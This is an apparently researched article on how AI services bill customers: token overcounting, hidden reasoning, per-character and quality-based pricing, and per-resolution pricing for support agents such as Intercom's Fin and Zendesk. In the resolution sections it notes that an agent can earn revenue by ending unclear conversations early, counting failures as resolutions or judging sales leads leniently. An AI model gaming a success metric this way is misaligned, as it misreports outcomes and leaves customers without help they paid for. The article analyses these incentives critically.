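Chen and colleagues caution that a flag shows only that a service behaves as a padded one would, since they couldn't see how any of the services worked. A reseller might add instructions that it believes improve the answers, or run a different model from the one it advertises. Adding instructions without disclosing them would count as padding under the researchers' definition, even if the reseller didn't intend to raise the bill.

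The test assumes that customers can see every output token they pay for and that the provider counts them correctly, so it doesn't cover hidden reasoning. The first assumption may not hold for every model in the sample. If the token counts for GPT-5.6 Luna included hidden reasoning, a long trace could make the increase in the visible answer look small and trigger a flag without any padding. The test also isn't designed to detect a provider that lengthens only the hidden reasoning, which might leave the visible answers unchanged.

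## Charging for something other than tokens

Audits are meant to catch false token counts, but the provider still profits from every token it bills. Some researchers and companies have instead based prices on other things, such as characters, quality or finished tasks.

### Two tokens or four

A provider can overcharge without changing the text of the answer. In the opening example of *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), a customer asks for the oldest city in the world, and the model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and the customer would see the same word.

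The paper defines the provider's profit as

profit = price of the reported tokens − cost of generating the actual tokens − cost of preparing the report

At a fixed price per token, reporting four tokens instead of two doubles the provider's revenue. Its costs barely change, because the model has already generated the output and splitting tokens at random takes almost no computation. The provider therefore earns the most by reporting as many tokens as possible.

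Competition can make this worse. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens, while a dishonest rival charges $5 for the same model but reports twice as many tokens. Customers would pay the same for the same text, but those who compare list prices would choose the rival.

Publishing the model's probabilities would make such reports riskier, because customers could reject sequences the model would never have produced. Many services let a model choose each token only from the most likely candidates, up to a combined probability *p*. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest report consistent with this rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

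But a provider can profit without finding the longest plausible token sequence. The researchers' simple method splits a few tokens, runs the new sequence through the model once to check whether it is plausible, and reports the true sequence if it isn't. With a small Llama model, this raised the token count by up to 11.2% when *p* was 0.99, 1.8% when it was 0.95, and 0.28% when it was 0.90. The answers were 200 to 300 tokens long, and each check used about as much energy as generating six tokens, so the fraud was easily profitable when *p* was 0.99. These results come from settings that make the model's word choices more random than usual, as in creative writing.

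Even honest providers charge different amounts for the same text. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) sent models the same prompts 100 times each. A Qwen model produced the same German translation of a sentence twice, using 26 tokens the first time and 28 the second, a difference of 7.7%. In German, the differences reached 15%.

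Chatzi and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps per-token billing. They restrict the model to the one sequence of tokens that its tokenizer would produce for a given text, and report that this barely affects quality or speed. A customer who had the tokenizer could then count the tokens in the visible text exactly.

### A price per character

Artola Velasco and colleagues prefer to remove the provider's incentive to misreport tokens. They consider additive pricing, in which the price of a text is the sum of the prices of its tokens. They find that only schemes that add up a price for each character never reward a provider for reporting a different token sequence for the same text.

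The proof is short. If two ways of splitting "Damascus" had different prices, the provider could report the more expensive one, so all of them must cost the same. One way is to split the word into its eight letters, so the price of the word must equal the combined price of its letters, however the model generated it. If every character has the same price, the customer pays for the length of the text.

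A provider can set that price so that it keeps its average profit margin:

price per character = price per token × average number of tokens per character

At an average of four characters per token, a price of $40 per million tokens equals $10 per million characters. Under per-character pricing, "Damascus" costs $0.00008, the same as two tokens do now, and reporting it as four tokens instead of two no longer doubles the charge.

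The margin on individual answers would vary. In tests with the same Llama model, a provider that had earned 20% on every answer would still have profited on 92.4% of them after the change. The losses came mainly from text with few characters per token. Russian and Chinese answers tend to have fewer characters per token, so customers who use those languages would pay less than they do now.

Pricing by character does little to prevent overcharging for hidden reasoning. A trace of 3,000 tokens has about 12,000 characters, which would cost $0.12. The provider could report 24,000 characters and charge $0.24, and the customer couldn't check the count without seeing the text. The theorem covers only false reports about text that both sides can see.

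Providers would also still earn more from longer text, as the researchers acknowledge. A model that repeats its calculation four times produces more characters as well as more tokens. Charging by the character would even make wordy English more profitable than compact symbols, which might make traces easier to read but wouldn't shorten them.

### Paying for quality

A customer could instead pay for the quality of the answer. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proposes contracts of this kind to stop providers from charging for their best model while running a cheaper one. The customer promises a payment for each possible quality score, the provider chooses a model and generates the answer, and an automated evaluator scores it. The provider keeps the payment minus its costs.

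The same method works if the provider chooses between short and long reasoning. Here is an invented example in which the customer pays only for correct answers:

| | Cost per task | Correct answers | Profit at $0.20 per correct answer | Profit at $0.30 | Profit at $0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | $0.02 | 70% | $0.12 | $0.19 | $0.26 |
| Long reasoning | $0.08 | 90% | $0.10 | $0.19 | $0.28 |

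The provider switches to long reasoning once the payment exceeds

difference in cost / difference in success rate = $0.06 / 0.20 = $0.30

This is also what it costs to produce one more correct answer, so long reasoning is worthwhile if the customer values a correct answer at more than $0.30. A customer who pays the full value gets the right amount of reasoning but keeps none of the benefit. A customer who values a correct answer at $0.40 and pays $0.25 gets short reasoning, even though long reasoning would be worthwhile.

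Customers don't know the provider's costs, so Saig and colleagues have them assume an upper limit on the cost difference. If the customer knows only that long reasoning costs at most $0.08 more, a payment of $0.08 / 0.20 = $0.40 is always enough. In their coding tests with three sizes of Llama model, using an upper limit raised the payment by about 15%.

The payment was higher on the easier of two sets of programming problems. The large model's lead over the smaller ones was narrower there, so a correct program was weaker evidence that the provider had used the large model. Hidden reasoning could have the same problem, because long reasoning often improves accuracy by only a few points. If the gap in the example were 5 points instead of 20, the payment would have to be $1.20.

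For conversations, GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. The contract with the lowest maximum payment paid nothing for the worst answers, a bonus for the best, and a fixed amount for the rest. Uncertainty about costs raised that maximum from $6.16 to $6.63 per million tokens. (The paper calls this a 1.7% increase, but it is 7.6%.) Another contract had a lower average payment, $4.82 instead of $5.48, but paid only for top scores, which might deter a risk-averse provider.

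In principle, these contracts are well suited to hidden reasoning because they require neither the trace nor a token count. They depend on an evaluator that both sides accept and on reliable estimates of how often each option succeeds. The experiments used old models without a separate reasoning phase, and calculated payments from benchmark scores rather than observing how a provider responded.

### Customer support at $0.99 a conversation

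Companies already sell AI customer support by the result. According to CX Foundation (2026), nearly all of them charge for a "resolution" but define the term differently.

Intercom, a maker of support software, sells an AI agent called Fin for $0.99 per resolution. A resolution means that Fin answers a question and the person then confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more (Sher, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*). Companies that use other support software can buy Fin for $49 a month, which includes 50 resolutions, and pay $0.99 for each additional one. For these companies, 24 hours of silence after the last answer counts as a resolution. Futurum Group's *Will Zendesk's Resolutions-Driven Strategy Resonate With Customers?* reports that Zendesk, a competitor of Intercom, charged $1.50 or more per resolution in 2025.

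A fixed price per result makes the seller pay for excess reasoning. Suppose output costs $5 per million tokens to generate and a conversation needs 2,000 output tokens besides the reasoning:

| | 10,000 reasoning tokens | 40,000 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of generating the output | $0.06 | $0.21 |
| Profit if output sells at $10 per million tokens | $0.06 | $0.21 |
| Profit if a resolution sells for $0.99 | $0.93 | $0.78 |

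The additional 30,000 tokens raise the seller's profit by $0.15 under token billing and lower it by $0.15 under the fixed price. The seller also earns nothing under the fixed price by reporting tokens it never generated. If the seller rents its model from another company and pays by the token, the risk of hidden reasoning moves from the customer to the seller. The seller handles many similar conversations, so it is better placed than most of its customers to notice when token use rises.

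However, the seller also has reason to give up too early. At $0.99 per resolution, the seller profits from another $0.15 of reasoning only if it raises the chance of success by more than 15 percentage points. If each resolution saves the customer $6 of an employee's time, the same reasoning is worth its cost at a gain of 2.5 points. For any gain between those two figures, the seller would skip the reasoning and the customer would be worse off.

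Hard questions are the extreme case, because the seller can lose money by attempting them. If an attempt costs $0.21 and has a 10% chance of resolving the conversation, the seller expects only about $0.10 in revenue. It would do better to pass the conversation to a person immediately, even though an attempt would save the customer $0.60 on average. The contracts that Saig and colleagues study have the same limit, because a provider declines work if the expected payment doesn't cover its costs. A seller might still accept some unprofitable conversations to keep its advertised resolution rate high.

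### Who decides that the problem is solved

The seller can also earn more by counting failures as successes. Fini, another company in this market, concedes in its glossary entry *Resolution-based pricing* that an agent can earn revenue by ending unclear conversations early.

Sher confirms that Intercom charges when a frustrated customer reads Fin's answer and leaves. Intercom loses the $0.99 charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. It also cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period.

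Sales conversations carry a similar risk. Intercom's customers set the criteria for a qualified buyer, but Fin decides whether each potential buyer meets them. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin decides that the buyer does and $0.99 when it decides that the buyer doesn't, so Intercom earns more if Fin reads the criteria leniently.

Intercom has also widened its definition of success. An earlier version of Sher's page gave a price only for resolutions. Intercom now also charges $0.99 when Fin follows a procedure that the client company set up to end with a handover to an employee. Intercom argues that this outcome is valuable if the company wanted it. That is reasonable when Fin collects useful details before the handover, but the company then pays both Intercom and the employee.

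Zendesk's customers disputed its count of resolutions before it charged them anything. In *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (Shawna11, 2024), a thread copied from Zendesk's forum, one customer reported 2,100 resolutions in 30 days, of which people had confirmed only 401. At $1.50 each, with no free allowance, the 2,100 resolutions would cost $3,150, or $7.86 per confirmed resolution. Some people who left without confirming had probably got what they needed, so the real cost per solved problem would be between $1.50 and $7.86.

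Another customer found that in about 60% of the conversations Zendesk counted, the person had left. A third pointed out that a competitor could run up a company's bill by using a script to start thousands of trivial chats. Zendesk's staff admitted that the system had counted some conversations in which the bot didn't understand the question, and said they were correcting this.

Under rules from that period, Zendesk waited for 72 hours of inactivity and had an AI model check that the answer was relevant. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) separates "contained" resolutions, which the agent handled without human help, from "verified" ones, which have further signs that the customer was satisfied. Zendesk charges only for verified resolutions.

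This is a real improvement, but the seller still decides whether an issue was resolved. Zendesk calls the confirmation independent because a dedicated AI model does it, but Zendesk owns the model and earns money each time the model approves a resolution. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* says that agreeing on evidence of a resolution is much harder than naming a resolution as the unit of sale.

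Customers are still better off than those who buy hidden reasoning, because they can read the conversation. Since May 2026, Zendesk (2026) has listed the tickets it counts as resolutions, with the date and type of automation for each. A manager who doubts a charge can open the ticket and see whether the person got help. This check works for support questions but would work less well for legal or medical advice, where a wrong answer may look right for months.

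### Caps, quotes and receipts

Less drastic changes would keep the token as the unit of sale but alter the terms. They affect the three billing faults differently:

| Term | Overcharging | Overprovision | Underprovision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | limited by the cap | limited by the cap | work may stop unfinished |
| Fixed quote before a run | no gain | no gain | profitable |
| Quote as an upper limit | profitable up to the limit | profitable up to the limit | profitable once the limit is reached |
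| Itemized receipt | easier to detect | somewhat easier to detect | somewhat easier to detect |
| Reasoning sold at cost | still profitable | no gain | no gain |

**Caps** already exist, but a contract could strengthen them by barring the provider from billing for more output than the customer's limit allows. In the GPT-5.6 dispute, this rule would have cut the charge for the $7 chess move to $1.92, since the limit was 128,000 tokens and the price was $15 per million. That is still six times the correct charge of $0.32. The rule would also have cut the charge for the mathematics query from about $240 to $1.92, which was the correct charge because the model did reach its limit.

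**Quotes** move the risk of a long run to the provider. Token use varies so much between runs that a quote for one query would need a large safety margin. Over many similar queries the variation partly cancels out, so a provider could quote for a batch with little risk.

Like any fixed price per request, a fixed quote rewards the provider for providing too little. With an upper limit, the customer pays for use up to the quoted amount. If the limit is 20% above the expected bill, padding can raise the bill by at most 20%.

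A contract could require the provider to issue **receipts** like the records that exposed the GPT-5.6 fault. Each request would have a receipt with an identifier, the effort setting and each token count, and the contract could set a deadline for correcting errors. But the customer can't read the hidden reasoning, so they would still have to take the reasoning count on trust.

**A separate price for reasoning** could remove the profit from longer traces. The provider earns the price minus the cost on a real token, but the full price on an invented one. If a million tokens cost $20 to generate, the options look like this:

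| Price per million reasoning tokens | Profit per million real tokens | Profit per million invented tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20 | $40 |
| $20 | $0 | $20 |
| $0 | −$20 | $0 |

No price removes every bad incentive. A provider that sells reasoning tokens at cost gains nothing by making the reasoning longer or shorter, but it can still profit by billing for tokens it never generated. Making reasoning free removes the incentive to overstate the count, but the provider then saves money by cutting the reasoning short.

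Selling reasoning tokens at cost seems the better choice, because a wrong count is easier to prove than a wasteful trace. It would also move the incentive to pad from the hidden reasoning to the answer, where customers could read the padding and count it. In the earlier example of a request with 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer, a provider that now charges $40 per million for all tokens would have to charge $240 per million for answer tokens to earn the same profit, which would give it a strong reason to write longer answers.

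That $240 gives providers a reason not to try this, because a company that adopted it alone would look six times as expensive as its rivals to anyone comparing list prices, even though the total bill would be the same. The right price would also be hard to set, since the cost of an extra token depends on how busy the chips are.

### What contracts and laws require

The available contract terms leave metering to the provider. In a copy of OpenAI's services agreement from June 2025, customers who pay by usage acknowledge that the company bases its fees on "the usage calculated by OpenAI." Google Cloud's terms from August 2020 were stricter, stating that Google's measurement of a customer's use "is final." Neither clause gives the customer a way to check the count. The clauses presumably don't excuse deliberate overcharging, but a customer who suspects an honest error has to convince the provider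 that it made one.

The EU's AI Act mainly addresses risks to safety and fundamental rights, and Artola Velasco and colleagues note that verifying bills isn't its primary purpose. They also argue that concern for reputation won't necessarily stop providers from misreporting tokens, because carmakers falsified emissions data despite regulation and well-known brands, and many smaller AI providers have less of a reputation to lose.

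Contracts for support agents are more specific about what the customer owes. Intercom's terms, for example, list which failed, abandoned and reopened conversations are free. A contract for reasoning tokens could also specify when customers don't have to pay for requests that time out, responses that reach the output limit without an answer, and tokens billed beyond that limit.
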